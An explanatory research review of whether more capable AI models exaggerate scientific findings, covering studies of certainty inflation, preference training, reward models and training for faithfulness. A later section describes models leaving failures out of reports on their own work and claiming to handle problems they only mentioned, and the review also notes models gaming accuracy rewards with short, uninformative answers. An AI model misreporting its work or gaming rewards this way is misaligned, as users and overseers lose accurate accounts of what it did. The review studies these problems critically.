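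where *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model left out the caveat half the time and *β* were 0.05, the trained model would leave it out about 83% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, and a reward model may fail to pick up such a small preference. But the model doesn't just copy the 52–48 split, because each answer it writes earns a little more without the caveat.

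By the same formula, if 52% of raters preferred the summary with the caveat, the model would include it 83% of the time. So preference training doesn't by itself favor exaggeration.

A model fitted to raters' actual choices also may not please its users. A rater who has never read the paper may prefer the smoother summary, while a patient deciding what to do about her liver might want to know about the alcohol.

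A press officer who learns that caveats may not reduce news coverage can start including them in her next release, but showing a model the same research won't change what its training rewarded. The developers would have to change the comparisons or the scoring, for example by giving raters the abstract so that they can see which summary left something out.

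## Whether more capable models exaggerate more

Strictly speaking, a more capable AI model is one that is better at hard tasks. Researchers often compare models by release date or size instead, because those are easier to find out. Newer models are usually also larger, more heavily trained and more capable, but not always. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on all four of the company's health tests "despite its smaller size".

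| What differs | A comparison that comes close to isolating it | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3.3 70B | Training data and every stage of training |
| Size | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 | The amount of training |
| Later training | Olmo 3 before and after preference training | Very little |
| Performance on hard tasks | None | Usually all of the above |

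The last row is the difficult one because developers make a model better at hard tasks by changing its size, data or training, and any of those changes could also affect how it reports research.

The 2025 study of overgeneralization mainly compared models by release date. The results for its two LLaMA models show that a newer model can overgeneralize more without being larger, but they don't show that better performance on hard tasks contributed.

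### How certain a rewritten finding sounds

Belem and colleagues tested whether models change the certainty of a finding when they rewrite it. They used 397 sentences from scientific papers in fields such as biology and psychology, and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose the X-ray sentences so that half sounded certain and half uncertain.

The models paraphrased each scientific sentence and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences too, and simplified them for patients. Their AI judge then compared each rewrite with the original. These are the results for five models from different families:

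| Model | Certainty changed: science, paraphrased | Certainty changed: science, as news | Certainty changed: X-rays, paraphrased | Increases per decrease: science | Increases per decrease: X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
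| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception. It raised and lowered the certainty of scientific sentences equally often, and it made X-ray findings less certain more often than it made them more certain. Yet it had by far the worst score for overgeneralization in 2025, so a model that often broadens claims doesn't necessarily make them sound more certain.

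In one of the scientific sentences, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano kept those words in its news version, but Claude, Gemini and Qwen wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this.

Some imbalance is inevitable if most of the original sentences are cautious, since cautious sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To check this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sentences by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, but lowered that of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain sentences more certain.

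When the judge compared the scientific sentences with news sentences that people had written about the same findings, it found a change in certainty in only 24% of cases, against 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is not controlled, because the journalists were writing real articles and may have had other information and aims. The pairs also came from a collection in which people had rated how well each news sentence matched the finding, and Belem and colleagues kept only the close matches. This probably removed some of the news sentences that distorted findings most, which may have favored the journalists.

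Most of the changes were also small. If we count only the cases where the judge chose its strongest answer, the models changed the certainty in 4% to 16% of the news rewrites. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. An older program, which scores each text separately, found changes in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites, fewer than the AI judge found when counting changes of any size.

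Hedges take up space, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, but shortening explains only part of the result. Among news rewrites that differed from the original by no more than one word, several models still raised the certainty of about half.

Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts or summarize each in one sentence, which is closer to everyday use. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. That rate is lower than for single sentences, but the changes were more lopsided, with 3 to 11 increases in certainty for every decrease. The researchers have not checked this version of the judge against human ratings, so the figures are provisional.

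#### Repeated rewriting

An AI summary may end up on a web page that another assistant later summarizes. To see how such a chain affects certainty, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had rewritten every sentence five times.

Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain barely changed. In one chain about tiny collections of fluid around the lungs, Claude changed "could be" to "may be present" and finally stated that the fluid was present.

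The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific sentences, which may be why they took longer to lose their hedges. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways.

#### Whether models strengthen what they believe

More knowledgeable models might exaggerate more because they are more likely to agree with a finding already, and so state it more firmly. Belem and colleagues asked each model whether it supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how strongly, then compared the answers with the changes the model had made. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to be meaningful and in the opposite direction from the one expected.

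This is evidence that prior belief is not the main cause of inflated certainty. Prior knowledge could still contribute to other kinds of exaggeration, such as presenting an association as a cause.

### Larger and smaller models from the same company

Because the five models above are mostly small and cheap, Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with larger models from three of the companies. The last column below is the first minus the second.

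| Model, smallest first in each family | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
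| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |

The larger Claude models exaggerated less. Their total fell by 19 points from Haiku to Opus, and almost all of the drop was in upward shifts.

The GPT models' error totals are close enough that the differences could be chance, but the larger model's errors were more cautious. The smallest model raised and lowered certainty about equally often, while the largest, GPT-5.4, lowered it twice as often as it raised it.

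Gemini showed the opposite pattern. The larger model changed certainty slightly less often than the smaller one, but it raised certainty just as often and lowered it less often. The ratio of increases to decreases was 1.8 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one.

In two of the families, the larger models are also newer. The largest Claude model has the highest version number, and the larger Gemini model is 3.5 rather than 3.1. Anthropic may have improved its training between versions, so Opus may have scored better because it is newer. Only the three GPT models share a version number, so they are the best test of size alone.

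When models paraphrased X-ray findings, there was no consistent trend with model size. The share of sentences that became more certain was 21%, 10% and 16% for the GPT models, from smallest to largest, and 20%, 11% and 17% for the Claude models. The middle model had the lowest share in both families. The two Gemini models were nearly equal, at 15% and 16%.

GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge, so its low total might reflect a preference for its own style, but the older scoring program, which is unrelated to GPT, ranked the GPT models in the same order.

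More recently, Singha Roy and colleagues tested research reports that draw on many sources, using four sets of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated its evidence less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on all four sets, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol overstated its evidence less often than the smaller Luna on two sets and more often on the other two.

The gap between companies was much larger. The Claude models overstated their evidence about twice as often as the GPT models, and in the news task, the smallest GPT model raised certainty less often than the largest Claude model. Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic do differently seems to matter more than model size.

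The models overstated conclusions in the research reports partly because they hadn't read their sources. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered the share nearly as much. A more capable model that skims search results could easily exaggerate more than a weaker one that reads the papers.

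Extra training can also matter more than size. Lyu and Ke tested DeepSeek-R1 70B, a version of Llama 3 70B that developers had trained further on reasoning examples from a much larger model. Its very short summaries of papers scored higher than those of Llama 4, a newer model with more parameters. But Lyu and Ke judged the summaries largely by how similar they were to ones researchers had written, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less exaggeration.

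### Accurate details and generous conclusions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares two larger models with smaller ones of the same generation. The models and three experts read 24 papers on whether a virus like one that causes breast tumors in mice might cause breast cancer in people, and answered a long questionnaire about each paper. The researchers then checked 75 of each model's written answers against the papers and the experts' answers.

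| Model | Distorted or invented details | Points the experts made that the model left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (smaller) | 2 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (larger) | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Nano (smaller) | 7 | 66 |
| GPT-5 (larger) | 0 | 67 |

The larger models distorted less and omitted slightly more. The difference in omissions is too small to mean much, and a separate scoring of the answers found no significant difference in completeness. The difference in distortions is clearer, although GPT-5 Nano's seven cases were only four distinct errors, some repeated.

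Those errors were mistakes about methods, such as misreading a table or a laboratory term, rather than exaggerated findings. In one case, GPT-5 Nano wrongly reported that a study lacked proper controls, which made the evidence look weaker than it was.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had no distortions, but it rated the papers significantly more favorably than the experts did. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which is very weak evidence that a virus causes the disease. Pro still credited the paper with meeting eight of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and Flash credited it with meeting all ten. Both GPT-5 models applied the criteria much as the experts did.

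A model can get every detail right and still overstate what a study shows. A test that counts only false statements would miss such overstatement, so it would make Gemini 2.5 Pro look more reliable than its conclusions are.

### Models that score higher on hard tests

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of capability. Researchers often ask an assistant whether anyone has already studied a question, and the assistant can discourage them by exaggerating how much earlier papers have settled.

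Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that a 2026 conference had just accepted. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the models' searches excluded them, so the questions still appeared open in the evidence available to the models. In one session, each model responded normally to a researcher's question. In another, it had to use the same evidence to answer, yes or no, whether anyone had studied the question.

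One question was whether earlier research had tested if a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share in conversation. GPT-6 Sol normally answered, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When asked for a verdict, it answered no and gave a 30% chance that an earlier study existed. The paper it had cited tested different privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

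This was typical. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open but clearly told the researcher so in only 8% of its normal answers. The models also exaggerated how closely individual papers answered the question. In 34 of the 43 cases where they described a paper as answering the question or coming very close, an independent check found several important differences. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

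Zyskind then gave 22 models identical papers and compared their results with their scores on a public index of AI performance. Models with higher scores made more accurate yes-or-no judgments, with a correlation of 0.65. They also had a larger gap between what they judged and what they told the researcher:

gap = percentage of questions judged open − percentage clearly described as open

The gap correlated very strongly with the index (0.81), but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Suppose a weak model judges 60% of the questions to be open and describes 50% as open, so its gap is 10 points. A stronger model that judges 95% to be open and also describes 50% as open has a gap of 45 points, though its answers are no worse. Some of the correlation must therefore come from better judgment, and the gap alone can't show that stronger models exaggerate earlier papers more. The 22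 models also differed in size, date and training all at once.

Caution could partly explain why models avoid calling a question open, since a single overlooked paper would prove them wrong. But it can't fully explain it. In another set of questions, when models put the chance of an earlier study at 10% or less, 127 of their 210 normal answers still suggested that earlier work had answered at least part of the question.

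Better recall of training data may also contribute. Models hedged less when Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with a less relevant one, but the effect was much smaller if the model could recall the missing paper from training. More capable models recall more papers, but the correlation with the gap remained after Zyskind accounted for this.

The models already had the information they needed to answer better. Zyskind used a fixed template to build new answers from each model's own verdict and checks of the papers. The share of Astra's answers that clearly described an open question as open rose from 8% to 95%. Similarly, with causal claims, models could explain what was wrong with the evidence but rarely did so unprompted. In both cases, greater ability did not automatically give users better answers.

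### Evidence on assistants in use

An older concern was that larger models would answer wrongly when they should decline. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right but avoided fewer, so wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. The newest models in that study, such as GPT-4, date from 2023.

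Factual errors seem to have become less common since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical and legal questions. Luna made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

These tests measure whether claims are true, not whether they stay within what a particular paper says. A grading model searched the web and marked false claims, so a true claim would pass even if it went beyond the paper a user had asked about. An assistant could therefore make fewer factual errors each year while still making claims that go beyond the papers it summarizes.

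*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two leading Chinese models. People rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful than the models', by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they rated the summaries by GPT and Claude as more coherent, so someone who judged only how well a summary read could easily prefer the less faithful one.

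For science news, the study's result depended on the method. When automatic checkers compared each summary only with its source text, a strict test of faithfulness, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models. When the checkers could also use outside knowledge, the human summaries' scores recovered. Liu and colleagues think this is because human writers often add true background on purpose, while models more often make up what they add. The checks covered every sort of unsupported claim, so they don't show whether people or models exaggerated more.

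Models can also weaken or muddle a claim. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had an assistant write much of the essay were more likely to end up neutral. But when the researchers asked a Claude Haiku model to correct only the grammar of a student essay, it dropped the "perhaps" from a conclusion that America was not ready for self-driving cars. It also reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. Abdulhai and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes or ages.

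Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* audited leading chatbots that the public already uses. The charity's fact checkers asked them the same questions every day for ten weeks and studied the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate. But on subjects where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots presented the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

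This is the same kind of mistake as applying a result from one group of patients to everyone. The test shows that current assistants still broaden claims in ordinary use, though its questions concerned public information, such as voter ID, rather than research findings. Without the same test on older chatbots, we can't tell whether the problem is growing.

### When a model reports on its own work

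AI models increasingly carry out tasks and then describe what they did. For example, a model asked to analyze data might report its results without mentioning that one of the files was missing.

Leaving out an obstacle is a little like leaving out a caveat, since both make a result look more solid than it is, but it is risky to draw conclusions about one from the other. Mentioning the limits of someone else's study doesn't make a model look worse at its job, whereas an honest report on its own work may reveal that it failed. If its training rewarded the appearance of success, the model may have learned to leave the failure out.

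A summary is also easier for the user to check, because anyone with the paper can compare it with the summary. To find out that a file was missing, a user may have to search through a long record of what the model did. The model can also report an obstacle only if it detected one, whereas a paper's caveats are usually in the text being summarized.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) provides some evidence on how earlier and newer models compare when they describe their own work. Zhang and Coston had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write programs to predict risks, such as whether a child would come to harm without help from social services. Past records are misleading here, since some children were safe only because they had received help. A program that ignored this would rate similar children as low-risk, and they might not get the help they needed.

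Without guidance, six earlier models never dealt with this problem in their programs for child welfare. Five newer models dealt with it in 23% of cases. In another 57%, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but wrote a program that didn't solve it.

Some of those explanations acknowledged the gap and included a warning that the program predicted what had happened under past decisions, so a user who read them would know not to rely on the predictions. Others could leave a user thinking the model had dealt with a problem it had only mentioned. When the prompt described how the predictions would be used, such mismatches became uncommon in the newer models but persisted in the earlier ones, at a rate of 8% in the child-welfare task.

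## Whether accuracy has to be traded against appeal

The research on press releases and on AI training suggests an argument that abler assistants will exaggerate more:

1. Human reporters exaggerate findings where others reward them for being easy to read and appealing.
2. Training rewards AI models for the same qualities.
3. More capable models are better at producing whatever training rewards.
4. Nothing in training rewards faithfulness as strongly.

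Therefore, more capable models exaggerate more.

The conclusion follows from the stated premises only if the most appealing summary a capable model can write is an exaggerated one. If the model can write a summary that is both faithful and appealing, it can score well in training without exaggerating. The stated premises also have weaknesses.

### Whether rewards explain human exaggeration

In the trial with British press offices, more accurate claims did not clearly reduce coverage, so exaggeration may not increase it. Press officers may still exaggerate because they expect more coverage. If so, they are a weaker analogy for AI, because preference training is based on raters' actual choices.

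### Whether training rewards the same things

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor vague answers, which make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A vague answer might say that exercise "supports health", while a specific one might explain that it reduces fat around the organs. The researchers used 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. A language model wrote a specific and a vague answer to each question, and three people judged each pair.

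The choices of four open reward models differed from the majority human choice in more than half of the pairs. The reward models favored the vague answers much more than people did. So did AI models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters favor broad answers, but this result counts against that. It still supports the premise, because the reward model guides the training. A reward model may amplify a slight preference in the raters' choices it learns from. For example, when only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models then favored jargon far more than people did.

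Developers can partly correct such biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that marked the vague, wordy or otherwise biased answer as worse. The models' average disagreement with people across five biases fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a standard test.

A vague claim is also not always exaggerated, and it can be less misleading than a specific one. "Coffee is good for you" is broader than anything in the coffee study, but "coffee halves your risk of liver disease" is probably more misleading.

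### Whether abler models are better at pleasing

Some reasoning models fit the argument well. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which makes them much better at math and code. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with similar models that had not been trained to reason this way, using six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Software split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for support.

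The software found support for 38.3% of QwQ 32B's claims and 51.4% of its counterpart's. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. The pattern was weaker for DeepSeek-R1, with support for 44.7% of its claims and 55.0% of its counterpart's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-R1's answers 55% of the time.

These models were more capable, more appealing and less accurate, but this doesn't show that appeal made them less accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect the cause was training on math and code with too little attention to facts. When they trained a small Llama model to reason about factual questions with a reward for accuracy, it became more accurate and slightly more appealing. The questions also came without a source text, so the errors were false or unsupported claims rather than exaggerations of a paper. In direct tests of certainty and overstatement, larger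 models did not consistently do worse than smaller ones.

A model that is better at earning a reward for appeal should also be better at earning other rewards, including one for faithfulness if its developers offer it.

### Whether anything rewards faithfulness

OpenAI's newer models make fewer factual errors, so developers seem to care about truth, but a true claim can still misrepresent the paper.

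General quality scores may barely reward even factual correctness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI judge scored an answer on a scale of 0 to 10. Correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1.

Companies don't publish how much weight their training gives to faithfulness, so outsiders can't check this premise for the leading assistants. Developers could also make this premise false more easily than any of the others.

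### An illustration with four drafts

An invented example shows why the weight on faithfulness matters so much. Suppose a grader scores each summary of the coffee study from 0 to 10 for appeal and for fidelity, which here means faithfulness to the paper. The reward is

reward = appeal + *w* × fidelity

where *w* is the weight on fidelity. A weaker writer can produce two drafts:

- **Draft A** (appeal 6, fidelity 9) gives the finding and its limits in stiff prose.
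- **Draft B** (appeal 8, fidelity 5) is lively but leaves out the limits.

At *w* = 0.5 the drafts tie, with 10.5 points each. Below that weight B wins, and above it A wins.

An abler writer can also produce two others:

- **Draft C** (appeal 8, fidelity 9) is as lively as B and as faithful as A.
- **Draft D** (appeal 9, fidelity 4) promises readers that three cups a day will save their livers.

Draft D scores 9 + 4*w* and draft C scores 8 + 9*w*, so D scores higher when *w* is below 0.2 and C scores higher when it is above. The table shows the highest-scoring draft at each of three weights.

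| Weight on fidelity (*w*) | Weaker writer's best draft | Its fidelity | Abler writer's best draft | Its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 5 | D | 4 |
| 0.3 | B | 5 | C | 9 |
| 0.6 | A | 9 | C | 9 |

Greater ability makes the summary less faithful in the first row and much more faithful in the second. In the third, it makes the summary more appealing without making it less faithful. A more capable assistant has a wider range of drafts to choose from, and which one it chooses depends on the reward.

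The example depends on draft C being possible. It often should be, because Bott and colleagues found that a caveat at the end of a science story didn't make it less interesting. But if a user wants the answer in eight words, there may be no room for a caveat. Without C, the more capable writer would choose D at any weight below 0.6. The weaker writer switches to the faithful draft at 0.5, so between those two weights greater ability would make the summary worse.

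### When the grader cannot see the loss

So far the grader has known each draft's true fidelity. A rater who hasn't read the paper may not notice that D leaves anything out. If D looks as faithful as C, it scores 9 + 9*w* and C scores 8 + 9*w*. D then wins at every weight, so it will still rank first if a developer responds to complaints by raising *w*.

A grader might also notice part of the loss. D's fidelity is 5 points lower than C's, so if the grader notices a share *p* of that gap, C wins only when

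*w* > 0.2/*p*

The weight must be above 0.2 if the grader notices all of the loss, and above 0.8 if the grader notices only a quarter of it. If more capable writers also produce exaggerations that are harder to notice, *p* will fall as capability rises, and a weight that worked for an older model may fail for a newer one.

Automatic graders can miss the loss too. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained models with a checker that looks for contradictions between an answer and web pages. Such a checker could approve "Coffee protects the liver" if a dozen news stories repeat the claim and none contradicts it.

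### What happens when users ask for accuracy

If models exaggerate because they can't summarize more accurately, telling them to be accurate shouldn't help. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three requests. In the first they simply asked for a summary, in the second they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and in the third they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. Of those abstracts, 20 already had generalized conclusions.

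| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Only Claude 3.5 improved, and its drop from 31 to 24 could be due to chance. The step-by-step request made no significant difference on average, though it seems to have helped LLaMA 3.3 and hurt DeepSeek.

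A lack of ability can't explain why DeepSeek went from 46 generalized summaries to 87, because it had avoided generalized conclusions in at least 41 more summaries when given the simple request.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction to avoid inaccuracies backfired in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Another possibility, also untested, is that the instruction made the summaries longer, giving them more chances to include a broad sentence. Researchers could check this by comparing the lengths of the published summaries. The models may also have applied "inaccuracies" only to wrong facts, which would explain why the instruction didn't help but not why it made the summaries worse.

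Belem and colleagues had more success with instructions that described what to keep. They added three in turn: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the original degree of certainty. With all three, the share of news rewrites that changed a finding's certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged across five models. For paraphrases it fell from 50.6% to 40.1%.

Paraphrases strengthened claims more often than they weakened them until the researchers added an instruction about certainty. With no added instruction, 26.7% of paraphrases sounded more certain than the original. The first two instructions lowered this share only to 24.6%. Adding the third, the one about certainty, lowered it to 19.4%, which made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. The researchers always added the instructions in the same order, so the effect of the third one by itself is unknown.

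So the models could be more faithful than they were by default, at least on average. Okumura's experiment also suggests this, since one added sentence made models cautious about causal claims. But about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. Some of that is probably error by the AI judge, and some may be a real limit of these models. Belem and colleagues conclude that the instructions balanced the errors more than they prevented them.

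An instruction that works in one study may fail in another, and few users will think to write "preserve the degree of certainty". Developers could add such instructions without users seeing them. Peters and Chin-Yee propose having software ask for past-tense summaries, although their follow-up research suggests that the past tense barely changes how the public reads a claim.

### Conflicting results on temperature

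Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely word, than at 0.7. They recommend 0 for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that models changed the certainty of findings 9% to 20% more often at 0 than at 1, and most of the extra changes made claims stronger.

The studies differ in the models, the tasks and the kind of exaggeration they measured, and nobody has tested which difference matters. One possible explanation is that a low temperature strengthens whatever tendency a model has. Suppose a model gives "protects" a 55% chance and "may protect" a 45% chance. At a temperature of 1, it writes "may protect" 45% of the time, and at 0 it never does. If the chances were reversed, a temperature of 0 would preserve the hedge every time.

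Belem and colleagues told the models not to copy phrases from the original when paraphrasing scientific findings, which could have made the models more likely to drop a hedge than to keep it. The simple request for a summary had no such rule, so the likeliest wording may often have been the abstract's own. Researchers could test whether the rule had this effect by running both tasks at several temperatures, with and without it.

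### Training that rewards accuracy

Several recent methods put a reward for accuracy into training itself, and some of the researchers also measured whether the answers became less appealing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward much like the one in the illustration, except that the adjustable weight is on appeal:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μP*

*T* is the number of claims in an answer, and *F* is the number that a web search supports. The first term is therefore roughly the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. *P* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried several weights on a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. If two answers both came from the original model, each would win half the time, so 50% is the baseline in the last column.

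| What training rewarded | Supported claims | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and the judge's preference | 68.1% | 54.4% |

When the model was rewarded for accuracy alone, its answers became less appealing because it learned to add true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the judge's preference to the reward fixed this and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The resulting answers are the real counterpart of draft C, which is both more faithful and more appealing than what the model wrote before.

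Chen, Asai and colleagues found another way to keep answers appealing. Their reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction in the answer and 0 otherwise. They compared it with two other rewards on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The last column shows the score on AlpacaEval, a standard test in which an AI judge compares answers.

| What training rewarded | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
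|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, scored by an AI judge | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions at all | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training for general quality made the answers slightly less accurate and barely more appealing. The all-or-nothing reward cut errors the most, and the AlpacaEval score hardly fell. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only went from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. However, when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing short, uninformative answers.

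#### Attempts to reproduce these gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce the published results of five methods for making models more accurate, and could not fully reproduce any of them. The most relevant is FLAME, whose developers had reported that it improved accuracy without making answers less helpful. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain in accuracy, but their AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. They had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may explain part of the gap.

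They also retrained a model with the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points, far less than the published gain. However, they used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the result doesn't show that the full method fails. The researchers did not test the all-or-nothing reward.

The reproduction also shows how a grader can miss a loss of usefulness. The standard software for checking claims gives credit for any true statement, relevant or not. For each method that wrote long answers, more than a third of the biographies contained true statements that didn't address the request. Another method learned to answer with a single short sentence, which gave it the highest accuracy score on biographies but made it almost useless.

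#### What the tests leave out

AI judges, rather than human users, made all of these comparisons of appeal, and AI judges favor vague answers more than people do. People's opinion of the answers could therefore rise or fall even if an AI judge's score holds steady.

The methods also reward agreement with the web rather than with a particular paper. Two other methods come closer to what research summaries need. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes training a model to stick to a text the user supplies, with a separate score for how readable and coherent its summaries are. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) describes training that rewards summaries of conversations for being consistent with the conversation and in line with human judgments. Neither method specifically targets exaggerated findings.

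*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for accuracy, a reward for answers that people like, and a penalty for length. In a summary of research, the length penalty could discourage caveats and so work against the accuracy reward.

### Training that rewards calibrated wording

Other researchers train models to hedge when they are unsure. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models hedge poorly by default and improve only with explicit instructions or further training.

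Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, split the task of expressing uncertainty into two steps. A model first learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. It gets a higher reward when the score matches how consistently it gives the same answer to a repeated question. A second model then turns each score into a hedge that suits the audience, such as "probably" or "it's possible that".

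Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.54 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means that the wording matches the model's confidence exactly. Its accuracy didn't suffer, going from 55% to 57%. Even with special instructions, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, although both answered far more questions correctly. The small model scored higher because its developers had trained it for this skill, which suggests that careful wording doesn't depend mainly on general ability.

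People rated the new hedges more natural than those of an earlier method 98% of the time and more helpful 95% of the time. The earlier method, from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), tends to repeat the same phrases. Both methods hedge, and nobody asked people to compare the new answers with confident ones, so the study can't show whether hedging made the model less appealing.

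This training also matches the model's wording to its own confidence, not the scientists'. If a model were sure that coffee protects the liver, it could drop the scientists' "may" and its wording would still match its confidence. For research summaries, the wording would have to be scored against the certainty expressed in the paper. Belem and colleagues propose rewarding rewrites that preserve the source's certainty, or having a checker reject those that don't, but they haven't tried either.

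A full test would train one copy of a model with a reward for appeal, and another with the same reward plus one for matching each paper's scope, causal wording and certainty. Readers would choose between the two models' summaries, some with the paper's abstract to hand and some without it. If readers without the abstract liked the faithful summaries just as much, developers would have little reason not to add the second reward. If those readers preferred the exaggerated summaries, developers would have to give up some appeal to make their models faithful.
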